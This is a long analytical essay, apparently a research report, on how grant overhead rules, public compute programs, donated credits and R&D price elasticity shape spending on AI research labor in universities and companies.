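| One server | None | $100,000 |
| Twenty $5,000 computers | $55,000 | $155,000 |
| Postdoc's pay and benefits | $55,000 | $155,000 |
| Graduate students ($60,000 in pay, $40,000 in tuition) | $33,000 | $133,000 |

An investigator who drops a planned $100,000 server and buys AI services instead gets only about $64,500 worth, because the rest goes to overhead. If the money comes from a postdoc's pay, the whole $100,000 can go to AI services, because salaries already carry overhead. Overhead raises the cost of a researcher-equivalent of AI labor from $10,000 to $15,500, but it also raises the cost of a $100,000 human researcher to $155,000, so AI labor is still ten times cheaper. The rule therefore favors buying servers over AI services, but it doesn't favor hiring people over buying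 AI services. Graduate students are a partial exception, because tuition carries no overhead. The $133,000 that the students cost would buy about $86,000 of AI services after overhead.

The advantage for machines is large enough to change what laboratories buy, because a server could cost up to 55% more than the AI services it replaces and still use less of the grant. But a server can only run models that developers have released for others to run, so the overhead rule also favors those models over ones sold only as a service. Laboratories normally also need the agency's written approval to buy a server, because the rules class information technology as general-purpose equipment.

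One reason to leave equipment out of the base is that a university would otherwise collect $550,000 in overhead on a $1 million microscope, which probably doesn't create nearly that much administrative work. The same argument applies to a large AI bill, which may take an accountant no longer to process than a small one. The AI company's price also already covers the electricity and the building. A server in a university basement uses the university's electricity and space, but its purchase brings in no overhead to pay for them.

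It is less clear whether overhead applies to machines rented by the hour. The overhead base excludes rental costs and includes services, but the definitions don't make clear which of the two a cloud machine is. Overhead applies to the full cost of a contract with an AI company, but only to the first $50,000 of a grant passed on to a partner laboratory.

### Universities that waive overhead on cloud services

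Some universities have at least partly removed the incentive to buy machines instead of computing services. UC San Diego's *Cloud Services* describes an exemption from overhead that began in July 2017. It covers computing and storage from the university's own IT department and supercomputer center, and cloud services under contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The university had found that overhead could encourage researchers to buy their own machines, sized for the busiest days and mostly idle otherwise.

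The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill stopped charging overhead on cloud software and infrastructure in January 2023. Several research sponsors had restricted these charges, and other universities were already waiving them. The University of Illinois' *Modified Total Direct Costs (MTDC)* describes a similar waiver for cloud services and the campus computing cluster. Illinois calls the waiver discretionary rather than a formal exclusion under the federal rules, which suggests that it regards cloud computing as a service rather than a rental. The waiver doesn't apply at the Chicago and Springfield campuses.

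None of these policies mentions AI models. At UC San Diego, a model bought through one of the three cloud companies would probably be exempt, because it would appear on the same bill as other cloud services. The same model bought directly from its developer probably would not be, since the exemption names only those three suppliers. At a 55% rate, $100,000 of the same tokens could cost a grant either $100,000 or $155,000. UNC's cloud software category is broader, listing "Microsoft, Adobe, Tableau, etc.", so it might cover an AI subscription from any company.

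Universities may hesitate to extend these waivers to AI research labor. Waiving overhead on cloud storage costs a university little, but when AI replaces a postdoc, the university loses the overhead it collected on the salary. For an $80,000 salary at a 55% overhead rate, that is $44,000 a year. If NIH-funded laboratories moved $1.5 billion a year from pay to AI, as in the earlier estimate, and every university waived overhead on that spending, universities would lose about $800 million a year.

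### The dispute over a 15% cap

The Trump administration tried to cut overhead much further. Between February and May 2025, the NIH, the Department of Energy, the NSF and the Department of Defense each announced a 15% cap on universities' rates. The NIH pointed out that private foundations pay much lower rates and argued that more of its money should go directly to research. Universities reply that the costs are real and that someone has to pay them. According to the Congressional Research Service, universities already recover only about 71% of their indirect research costs.

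A lower rate would make AI services cheaper for a grant. At 15%, $100,000 of metered use would cost $115,000, and the $155,000 that now buys $100,000 of use would buy about $135,000. The advantage for machines would also shrink from 55% to 15%. But the savings would come out of money that now pays for laboratories, administration and electricity, and some of those costs would have to be paid in other ways.

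Federal judges blocked all four caps. In the NIH case, an appeals court upheld the decision in January 2026. A district court in Massachusetts struck down the NSF's cap in June 2025, but the NSF kept a clause in new awards that would have applied the 15% rate if a later ruling allowed it. Universities therefore couldn't be sure how much overhead those awards would eventually cover.

Congress then required the NSF and the Department of Energy, in their 2026 spending law, to keep using the overhead rates in effect in fiscal 2024. The annual laws that fund the NIH have barred changes to its overhead policy since fiscal 2018. The Department of Defense can't change its rates until it has worked out an alternative with the research community. NSF's *Policy Notice* (2026) withdrew the agency's cap effective September 1, 2026, and removed the clause from existing awards.

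The dispute could return, because most of these protections are in annual spending laws that Congress has to renew. For now, universities can budget for AI use at their negotiated rates.

### The proposal to rewrite the rules

In May 2026 the White House budget office (OMB) and about 40 agencies proposed a broad rewrite of 2 CFR 200. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) gave October 1 as the planned start date, but a stopgap spending law signed on September 2 bars OMB from finalizing the rewrite, or anything substantially similar, through December 11 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) still described it as a proposal on December 7. The existing rules therefore remain in force, though the next spending law could let OMB go ahead.

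The proposal has little to do with compute directly. OMB lists no changes to the cost principles for equipment, computing devices or cloud servers. It also leaves the system of negotiated overhead rates unchanged, citing Congress's action in January. Overhead could still come under pressure through the review of awards. NAICU's *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*, a summary from an association of private colleges, reports that political appointees would review awards before agencies issue them, and that one of their criteria would favor institutions with lower overhead rates.

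Several other changes would affect how laboratories buy AI, including one to the existing section on subscriptions, which covers business, professional and technical periodicals. OMB would limit these costs to what an award requires and make universities get the agency's approval first. NAICU reads the proposal more strictly, as an end to federal payment for such periodicals. An AI service isn't a periodical, but a cautious university might apply the new rule to anything it buys by subscription. That would push more researchers toward metered prices, as Iowa's rule does.

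The proposal would also abolish fixed-amount awards, in which an agency pays an agreed sum and judges the recipient mainly on results. The cost principles mostly don't apply to these awards, so a laboratory has unusual freedom in how it buys compute. Fellowships have a similar exemption, which the proposal would apparently keep. If agencies follow the White House memo and fund more fellowships, some researchers could gain flexibility that others lose.

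The proposal would also make long compute contracts riskier. An agency can already end a grant that no longer serves its priorities. Under the proposal, it could end or suspend a grant whenever it decided that doing so was in its own interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). A university that had signed a two-year contract for one project might then have to find another use for the compute or pay for it from its own funds. Buying by the token avoids that risk, but the university pays the full metered price.

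### Rules in Britain and the European Union

Unlike the US system, the rules of UKRI, Britain's main public funder, make AI cheaper relative to people. UKRI normally pays 80% of a project's full economic cost, which includes overhead. Universities calculate most of this overhead from the amount of researchers' time in the project, so hiring a postdoc increases it but buying AI doesn't. Using AI in place of a second postdoc therefore reduces the overhead charged to UKRI as well as the pay. The university still has to cover the remaining 20% of the AI bill.

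Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, usually adds a flat 25% to a project's direct costs, with exceptions such as subcontracting. An AI service that costs €100,000 normally brings the university €125,000. For equipment, the program generally pays only the depreciation during the project. If a university writes off a €100,000 server over five years and uses it entirely for a three-year project, it can claim €60,000 plus 25%, or €75,000. The EU rule therefore favors services over machines, the opposite of the US one. (Some Horizon Europe grants are lump sums, and these leave the choice to the project.)

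Wellcome, a large British medical research charity, generally pays no overhead to UK universities, so equipment, salaries and AI services each use up only their own price from a grant. The university has to pay for a server's electricity and space from other income, which gives it a reason to prefer AI services over servers.

### How much the rules matter

These differences seem less important given how fast AI prices are falling. If the price of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, a 55% overhead charge delays a laboratory by only two to three months, and a 15% cap would shorten that delay by about two months. Iowa's rule affects heavy users much more, because the 20-fold price difference they face equals 15 to 23 months of falling prices. But the rule only affects how a laboratory can buy AI, and it would matter less if AI companies stopped selling heavy use so cheaply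 by subscription.

The requirement that spending benefit the project is different because lower prices don't relax it. A laboratory with a grant to study one protein can use as much AI as that study justifies, but it can't use the grant to run agents on other proteins just because they look interesting. This limit will matter more as AI gets cheaper, since a narrow project could buy all the AI work it can use long before it spends its grant. Rules on equipment approval and timing also restrict particular purchases, but a laboratory can usually get around them by buying a service instead of equipment or by waiting.

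Agencies could loosen most of these restrictions without a new law. They decide how broadly to define a project, and they could fund open-ended exploration of a whole field. They could also address subscriptions in the terms of their awards, which take precedence over the general rules on particular kinds of cost. A sentence in those terms allowing monthly AI subscriptions would probably remove most of the reason for a ban like Iowa's.

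## Can shared computers, donated credits and company projects get round the limit?

A laboratory doesn't have to pay for AI research labor if someone else supplies it. Governments run computers that researchers can use for free, AI companies and foundations donate credits and machine time, and some AI companies now do research themselves and publish the results. Most of this support also avoids the overhead rules. At a 55% overhead rate, $100,000 of donated credits saves a grant $155,000.

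### Free computing in the United States

The main US program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF leads. Its pilot began in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The NSF reports that more than 25 companies and nonprofits contribute to it.

A public machine, like a laboratory's own server, can run only released models, and the best of these are some months behind the best commercial ones. But NAIRR also gives out tokens and credits for commercial services (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, 2026). A full-scale request takes a three-page proposal (Texas Tech University, *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot*, 2025). If the request arrives by the 15th, reviewers typically decide by the end of the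 following month, and they may move a project to another machine if its first choice is full (NAIRR Pilot, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

In September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations center. The grant, $7 million a year, pays for a national portal, user support and coordination between suppliers, so it adds little computing capacity by itself. In August the NSF had announced a $100 million program to set up regional computing hubs with state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies.

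An older NSF program, ACCESS, shares out time on university supercomputers. NJEdge (2026), a New Jersey technology consortium, describes four sizes of request, from a short abstract for a first project to a ten-page proposal for the largest. ACCESS approves most requests in under 24 hours, but its current NSF funding ends in 2027.

The early NAIRR pilot gives an idea of how much research labor such a program could supply. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the combined speed of the pilot's machines at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, equal to roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. AI projects got only part of the machines' time, enough for about 3.2 × 10²⁴ calculations in total. The machines together could do that many in ten days, while a single H100 would need about 1.2 million hours.

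If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that allocation was worth about $3 million. Suppose it covered one year and researchers used all of it for AI research labor, so that s = 1. At c = $10,000, the budget identity gives:

N = sB / c = 1 × $3,000,000 / $10,000 = 300

At c = $100,000, it gives 30. The true number was probably lower, because many NAIRR projects train and test models, which counts as experiments. The pilot has grown since, but a tenfold gain for the roughly 40,000 people NSF grants support would take $3.6 billion of compute a year at c = $10,000, over a thousand times what the early pilot provided.

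### How much of the Genesis money is new

The Genesis Mission is much bigger. The Department of Energy leads it, and its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026) lists awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities among the contributions, so only part of the total can buy compute.

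Published figures account for about $3.7 billion. According to UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), the Department of War reported more than $1.5 billion over two fiscal years, the NIH $1.2 billion, and the Department of Energy $293 million for a first round of awards. The NSF announced nearly $600 million, including a network of automated laboratories that it now puts at $400 million. NASA expects to add over $100 million over several years, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Several other agencies mainly offered data.

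Only 6% to 9% of the $5 billion is clearly new money. UIDP reports that Congress had appropriated $300 million for Genesis by July. A separate count comes to at most $425 million. A 2025 budget law gave the Department of Energy $150 million for scientific AI models and its nuclear security arm another $115 million. The department's Office of Science then got $160 million more in fiscal 2026 than the year before, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The $425 million total assumes that this whole increase went to Genesis.

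Much of the rest is existing spending that fits the program's aims, or money that Congress has not yet approved. The NIH describes its $1.2 billion as "aligned with" Genesis, and had already committed some of the money. Kratsios told a House committee that the $5 billion would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

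The administration has asked Congress for $1 billion for Genesis in fiscal 2027. It also wants to move $1.2 billion from the Office of Science to a new office for AI and quantum computing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The House spending bill includes no money for the new office. It raises the Office of Science's budget by $125 million, and the House Appropriations Committee expects that budget to cover more work on Genesis as well as fusion, experimental facilities and the national laboratories.

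Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. The evidence of diversion is stronger at the NSF, though that money may not be going to Genesis. Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026) reports that the agency is withholding $1 billion for a special White House project. According to a summary of Mervis's *NSF cuts basic science program budgets by 20-30%*, people inside and outside the agency suspect that the money cut from these programs is paying for a $1.5 billion effort to commercialize discoveries.

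In the first round of Genesis awards, the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, or about one in 18 (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Further awards in October brought the total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One nuclear energy project received $60 million in the first round, leaving an average of about $840,000 for each of the others. A project that spent a tenth of that average on AI research labor could buy about eight researcher-equivalents for a year at c = $10,000, or less than one at c = $100,000.

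### Public computers in other countries

Europe has built larger public machines than the early NAIRR pilot could offer. EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU and national governments, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's generation. The British government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, and plans to expand public AI computing 20-fold by 2030.

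Asian governments more often charge for access. Users of Japan's ABCI supercomputer pay for computing time, while India subsidizes companies' chips so that researchers and startups can rent them for less than a dollar an hour. According to the Potomac Officers Club, Japan has also joined the United States in a $1 billion research effort under Genesis, starting with automated laboratories.

| Program | Money | Capacity | How researchers get access | Requests compared with supply |
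|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot (US) | $35 million for operations | About 5,000 H100s at first, part of the time | Proposal of up to three pages | |
| Regional hubs (US) | $100 million | Not yet built | Through regional partnerships | |
| Genesis, first awards (US) | $293 million | | Competitive grants | 18 applications per project |
| EuroHPC (EU) | About €7 billion, 2021–27 | About 24,000 chips in JUPITER alone | Competitive calls | |
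| Isambard-AI (UK) | £225 million | 5,448 chips | Competitive calls | |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | | 6,128 chips | Users pay | |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion over five years | About 38,000 chips in 2025 | Subsidized rental | |
| National supercomputers (Canada) | | 700,192 processor core-years | Yearly competition | 0.7 times in 2025, 1.9 times in 2024 |
| Pawsey partner scheme (Australia) | | | Partner projects apply | 1.6 times for ordinary processors, 1.4 times for graphics chips |

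A shortage can end quickly. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) tripled its ordinary processor capacity in 2025 while requests rose only 10%, so it could grant 84% of what researchers asked for, up from 43% the year before. But ordinary processors mostly run simulations and data analysis. AI models need graphics chips, and the Australian center still had more requests for these than it could meet (Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*).

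These ratios are a poor measure of need, because researchers ask for more of anything that is free and may inflate their requests if they expect them to be cut. On the other hand, some researchers who could use the machines never apply.

### Gifts from companies and foundations

The largest gifts now come through Genesis. Members of its public-private consortium have pledged more than $800 million, some of which may be in kind, and Google's share includes $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. That $40 million would buy 4,000 researcher-equivalents for a year at c = $10,000, or 400 at c = $100,000. It is many times what the early NAIRR pilot could supply, but the 16 largest drug companies together spend as much on R&D in about two hours.

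NAIRR depends heavily on donors too. Voltage Park, a company that rents out AI chips, gave it one million H100 hours (Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025)). By CSET's figures, that is nearly as much computing as the early pilot allocated to all its AI projects. At $2.50 an hour, the gift was worth $2.5 million.

Nvidia gives NAIRR projects at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month, according to the news site AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. A month's use of four servers, with eight chips each, would be worth about $58,000 at the same rental price. Using the free machines still costs money, because the NSF had to pay for staff to help research groups set up and run their work on Nvidia's service (UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF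 Grant to Enable AI Research*).

Most gifts to individual laboratories are smaller. In 2025 Anthropic began offering scientists up to $20,000 in credits over six months, with a preference for biology, while OpenAI's standard program for researchers offered up to $1,000. Foundations have also paid for machines. The Simons Foundation has helped fund Empire AI, a computing center shared by New York universities, though the state has provided most of the money.

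Companies usually value donated credits at list price, which is more than the credits cost them to supply. Donations also bring them future customers, because a laboratory that builds its work around one company's models may keep paying when the credits run out. Companies can therefore give generously when they have spare capacity, but give less when chips are scarce. A laboratory can safely use donated credits for a trial or a single large run, but relying on them in place of a postdoc for three years would be risky.

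### Research done by AI companies

AI companies have put more AI research labor into some problems than any science agency is known to have bought. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, as many total hours as 440 people work in a year. Gusev and Bernal Neira report OpenAI's claim that the same model has resolved more than 100 other open problems.

In October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checked version (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The result settles two other central problems in analysis, the branch of mathematics that grew out of calculus.

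On December 2 Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether a certain kind of transformation of an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude built one that doesn't. The Spanish site Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that the company's researchers confirmed the argument and that proof checkers accepted a formal version.

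No grant paid for these runs, and any mathematician can now use the results. AI companies also have a lower c than their customers because they pay for the computation rather than the list price. If the Navier–Stokes run cost OpenAI about $1 million, which is one outside guess, the company could run a hundred projects of that size for $100 million, compared with the roughly $250 million the NSF spends on mathematics each year. Public research budgets therefore no longer limit how much AI labor mathematics as a whole gets.

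Research budgets still limit what mathematicians can choose to study. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect AI companies to run agents across whole fields before releasing each new model, and to use the output to test and advertise it. A famous conjecture serves those purposes much better than a minor lemma that only a few specialists need. Those specialists still have to pay for the tokens or find a donor.

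Companies can also change what academics find worth doing. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working toward similar results in fluid dynamics, says OpenAI began its run after hearing of his progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had given its software. In September more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration that the companies' push to use open problems as benchmarks is harming their field. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that anyone with access to the models can work on such problems, so restraint by a few companies would not stop the practice. OpenAI has since set up an outside group of mathematicians to advise on assessing and communicating results, but the company still chooses the problems.

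An AI company has much less of an advantage outside theoretical research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) points out that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite large improvements in computing. Clinical trials also need volunteers, which more compute can't supply. Better AI could make recruitment harder if it finds treatments that suit narrower groups of patients, because each trial would then have fewer people to recruit from.

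Companies could try to avoid experiments by searching existing data, such as health records. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, object that such data can show correlation but usually not causation. Simulations let researchers test interventions, but they are often crude, and an AI agent may find a solution that works only because of a flaw in the simulation. Both methods can reduce the number of experiments by ruling out bad ideas early, which raises σ somewhat but doesn't remove the need for a laboratory.

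An AI company can also build its own laboratories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes two early robots that chose and ran their own experiments, Adam on yeast genes and Eve on potential drugs. King, who led the work on Adam, thinks such systems could make science faster and cheaper but could also concentrate scientific power. A company with its own laboratories would still have to pay for equipment and materials, and would probably prefer research that leads to products it can sell.

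### Shared computers or individual budgets

Access to compute was already very unequal before agents could do research. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. In the most recent year of another survey, research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the best-funded US computing departments and stayed nearly flat at the poorest.

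Gusev and Bernal Neira worry that unequal compute budgets will affect careers. Of two equally able researchers, the one with more money for compute will produce more, and hiring committees may credit the difference to talent. That researcher then wins the next grant and can buy still more compute. They ask whether institutions should provide computation as a shared resource, as they do libraries, but don't claim to know the answer.

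Most laboratories need a lot of compute for a few weeks and then very little, so sharing machines can keep them from standing idle. It also lets a researcher with a good idea but no grant get started. But a committee has to decide who gets the shared compute, while a researcher with money can buy it the same afternoon. Researchers with their own budgets, unlike those given free compute, also have to compare an AI run with other uses of the money, such as a new microscope.

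Free access doesn't produce equal use, either. R1 universities, the most research-intensive group in the United States, accounted for 71% of the users of NSF-supported national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and about three-quarters of the computing time. Some of that is expected, because these universities do most of the research. But Allen and Taufer argue that competing for resources also takes staff and time. The first deadline for Genesis applications came only about six weeks after the call opened, which favored universities that already had teams and grant offices.

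A small automatic allowance would avoid most of this paperwork. Giving $1,000 of tokens a year to each of the roughly 520,000 full-time equivalents in US university research would cost $520 million, or 0.4% of what universities spend on research. At c = $10,000, each person would get a tenth of a researcher-equivalent, enough for literature searches, coding and a serious test of an idea. The same $1,000 would buy five to ten times as much a year later if prices kept falling at the current rate. Larger runs could still go through competitions or individual grants.

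The allowance would set a minimum but not close the gap. A laboratory that spends $100,000 on AI for each researcher would still have a hundred times as much as the allowance provides, and falling prices would not change that ratio. How much the ratio matters depends on the field. In laboratory science, more AI labor adds little once it is cheap relative to experiments, so a rich laboratory's main advantage would be its instruments and materials. In mathematics and other theoretical fields, more AI labor keeps producing more results for much longer, so the worry that results will go to whoever can pay is well founded in those fields.

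## Would companies spend more on research if AI made it cheaper?

A company can raise its research budget whenever it expects the extra research to pay for itself. When AI makes research cheaper, the company can expect more projects to pay for themselves, but it can also do its existing projects for less money. Total spending rises only if the first effect is larger, which means the price elasticity of demand for research is above one.

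If the elasticity ε is the same at all prices and the cost of a unit of research falls to a fraction u of its old level, the company buys u^(−ε) times as much research and spends u^(1−ε) times as much money. For the program that spent half its money on thinking, a hundredfold fall in the price of thinking cut the cost of research to about 30% of its old level when σ was 0.5. With an elasticity of 1.5, a company would then buy about six times as much research and spend 1.8 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would buy 1.8 times as much research and spend 45% less. The table also shows what happens to thinking. All its figures except the elasticity are multiples of the original level.

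| Price elasticity | Research bought | Total spending | Spending on thinking | Thinking used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.18 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.33 | 33 |
| 2 | 11 | 3.3 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 2.6 | 22 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 120 |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the company's research budget grows by 80%, but its spending on thinking falls by two-thirds, because money moves to experiments just as it did on a fixed budget. If k is thinking's current share of the budget, the price elasticity of demand for thinking itself is:

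(1 − k)σ + kε

The price elasticity of demand for thinking starts at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. It falls to 0.59 by the time k reaches 9%, and because that is below 1, each further price cut shrinks the bill for thinking. Total research spending can therefore rise a lot without much of the increase going to AI labor. The company still uses 33 times as much thinking as before because the price has fallen so far.

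### Evidence from tax credits

Most of the evidence on this elasticity comes from tax credits, which lower what a company pays for research without changing the research itself. If a credit covers 10% of the cost and the elasticity is one, the company does about 10% more research. Its own spending stays the same, and the government pays for the increase.

Hall and Van Reenen reviewed the early studies in *How effective are fiscal incentives for R&D?* (2000) and concluded that a dollar of tax credit leads to roughly a dollar of additional R&D, which corresponds to an elasticity of about one. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen found a similar figure in *Do R&D tax credits work?* (2002), when they followed nine countries from 1979 to 1997 as their tax rules changed. A 10% fall in the cost of R&D raised spending by just over 1% at first and by just under 10% in the long run. Companies need time to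 hire people and start projects, so a study of the first year or two could easily miss most of the response.

Later studies compare individual companies, and several find larger effects. In 2008 the UK doubled the asset limit for its more generous R&D tax relief from €43 million to €86 million. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues compared companies just below the new limit with nearly identical ones just above it. The 2016 version of their paper estimated an elasticity of R&D of about 2.6. The published version, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), rules out an elasticity below two for patents, so the companies were not just reporting more R&D. Guceri and Liu (2019) studied the same reform with a different comparison group and estimated an elasticity of about 1.6. Rao (2016) used tax returns from US companies in the 1980s and found an elasticity of about two.

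Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think their estimate is high because smaller companies often lack the cash for projects they already want to do. A Canadian study by Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2020) is consistent with this explanation. When more small companies became eligible for a tax credit, their R&D spending rose 17%, and the response was larger among companies that owed no tax and got the credit as a cash refund.

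Large companies seem to respond much less than small ones. The OECD's *The effects of R&D tax incentives and their role in the innovation policy mix* (2020) estimates that each dollar of tax support brings $1.40 of extra R&D at small companies, $1 at medium-sized ones and $0.40 at large ones. For a small credit, this ratio roughly equals the elasticity. Large companies do most business R&D, so for business as a whole, an elasticity of one or a little less is probably a better guess than two.

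### From tax credits to a hundredfold price fall

Some of the R&D that companies report in response to tax credits is ordinary spending relabeled as R&D. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a Chinese policy that cut taxes for companies whose R&D passed a threshold, and estimated that relabeled expenses made up 24% of the R&D these companies reported. Britain's tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for about 17% of the R&D relief it paid in 2020–21. Cheaper AI gives companies no such reason to relabel spending, so the true elasticity could be lower than the tax studies suggest.

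Goolsbee (1998) argued that when the government spends more on research, part of the money just raises scientists' pay, because the number of scientists changes slowly. He calculated that ignoring this could make estimates of the effect of R&D policy 30–50% too high. AI labor may have this problem only in the short run, because companies can build more chips faster than universities can train scientists.

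The biggest difficulty is that AI could lower the cost of research far more than a tax credit does. A tax credit typically lowers it by 10 or 20%, and the response depends on how many projects were almost worth doing at the old price. We can't infer from that how many would be worth doing at a third of the price. A company may have plenty of projects just below its threshold and few good ones further down, or cheaper research may open up entire fields that nobody had considered.

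Competition could also raise or lower research spending. A company just under the British asset limit got a discount that some of its competitors did not, while a fall in AI prices reaches everyone. If all drug companies can search for the same targets at low cost, each is less likely to find one first, which makes research less profitable. But a company that doesn't join the search may lose its market.

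There is also some direct evidence on demand for AI itself. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one, which means customers spend slightly more when tokens get cheaper. However, these customers use AI for all kinds of work, not just research, and Gan cautions that they may respond more in the longer run.

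### Drug companies

With σ at 0.7, a hundredfold fall in the price of thinking would cut a drug company's research costs to 67% of their old level if thinking was originally 15% of the budget, or to 43% if it was 30%. The table applies these figures to the $159 billion that the 16 largest drug companies spent in 2025. The last column shows what the companies would spend on thinking, assuming AI did all of it.

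| Thinking's original share | Cost of research afterwards | Total spending, ε = 0.5 | Total spending, ε = 1 | Total spending, ε = 1.5 | Spending on thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 67% | $130 billion | $159 billion | $194 billion | $6–8 billion |
| 30% | 43% | $104 billion | $159 billion | $243 billion | $10–24 billion |

The companies now spend roughly $24 billion or $48 billion on thinking, depending on which share is right, so their spending on it would fall by about half or more in every case. But if thinking costs $1,000 a year per researcher-equivalent, a hundredth of a $100,000 salary, even $6 billion would buy six million researcher-equivalents for a year, and the companies would run out of trials to give them long before they ran out of money.

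The high estimates from small British companies can't apply here. With an elasticity of 2.6, if research costs fell to 43% of their current level, the 16 companies would spend $618 billion a year on research. If they now spend about a fifth of their sales revenue on R&D, as Eli Lilly does, that would be more than three-quarters of their revenue.

Economists have also studied how drug companies respond to larger markets. This is a similar question because a 1% rise in expected revenue improves a project's return about as much as a 1% fall in its cost. Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used changes in the age of the US population and found that a 1% larger market for a category of drugs led to around 4% more new non-generic drugs, but Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) estimated an increase of just 0.23%.

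Part of the gap may come from companies moving research between categories. If the population ages, a company can move money from acne drugs to heart drugs, which looks like a large response in heart drugs even if its total budget stays the same. AI would lower research costs in every category at once, so companies would gain less by moving money between them. That favors the lower estimate for total spending, though 0.23 would mean that drug companies spend far less when research gets cheaper.

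AI labor could save money by choosing drugs that are more likely to work, though it can't make clinical trials themselves much cheaper. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches approval. If better choices doubled that rate, companies would spend half as much on pre-approval trials for each approved drug. These trials take 49% of the budget, so the total cost of an approved drug would fall by about a quarter, even if research labor cost as much as it does today. A company that expected this could reasonably pay for more trials.

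So far, drug companies' purchases of AI are small compared with their research budgets. In October 2025 Lilly announced a supercomputer with 1,016 of Nvidia's newest chips. At $50,000 each, the chips would cost about $50 million, or 0.4% of the roughly $13 billion Lilly spent on R&D that year. In January 2026 Lilly and Nvidia announced a joint laboratory with up to $1 billion for staff, infrastructure and compute over five years. Even if Lilly paid for all of it, this would be about 1.5% of its R&D budget each year.

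Companies often pay their AI partners for results instead of labor. In 2024 Lilly and Novartis paid Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent, $82.5 million up front and agreed to pay up to nearly $3 billion more if the work met its goals. The billion-dollar totals in headlines about AI deals are therefore a poor measure of how much compute drug companies are buying now.

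R&D budgets don't yet show an effect of AI in either direction. The 16 largest companies' spending fell 3.6% in 2025, but accounting charges distort that figure. Lilly's R&D spending rose by about a fifth, mostly because its weight-loss drugs sold well. Its revenue grew 45%, so R&D fell from about 24% of sales to 20%.

Some companies say they will reinvest their savings. Pfizer plans to save about $500 million in R&D by the end of 2026, partly through better technology, and to put the money back into its drug pipeline, as a company with an elasticity of one would. In 2025 Merck announced about 6,000 job cuts, including some in research, as part of a plan to save $3 billion a year and reinvest it in new products and its pipeline. But the patents on Merck's best-selling cancer drug begin to expire in 2028, which would be a good reason to reorganize even without AI. It is also too early to see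 much effect from AI, because the strongest research agents went on sale only in 2026 and large companies often plan their trials years ahead.

### AI companies

AI companies already spend more of their research money on compute than on people. Epoch AI has compiled figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai from their filings, and for Anthropic from press reports.

| Company and period | Compute for R&D | Compute for customers | Staff | Other costs |
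|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million | $86 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million | $48 million |

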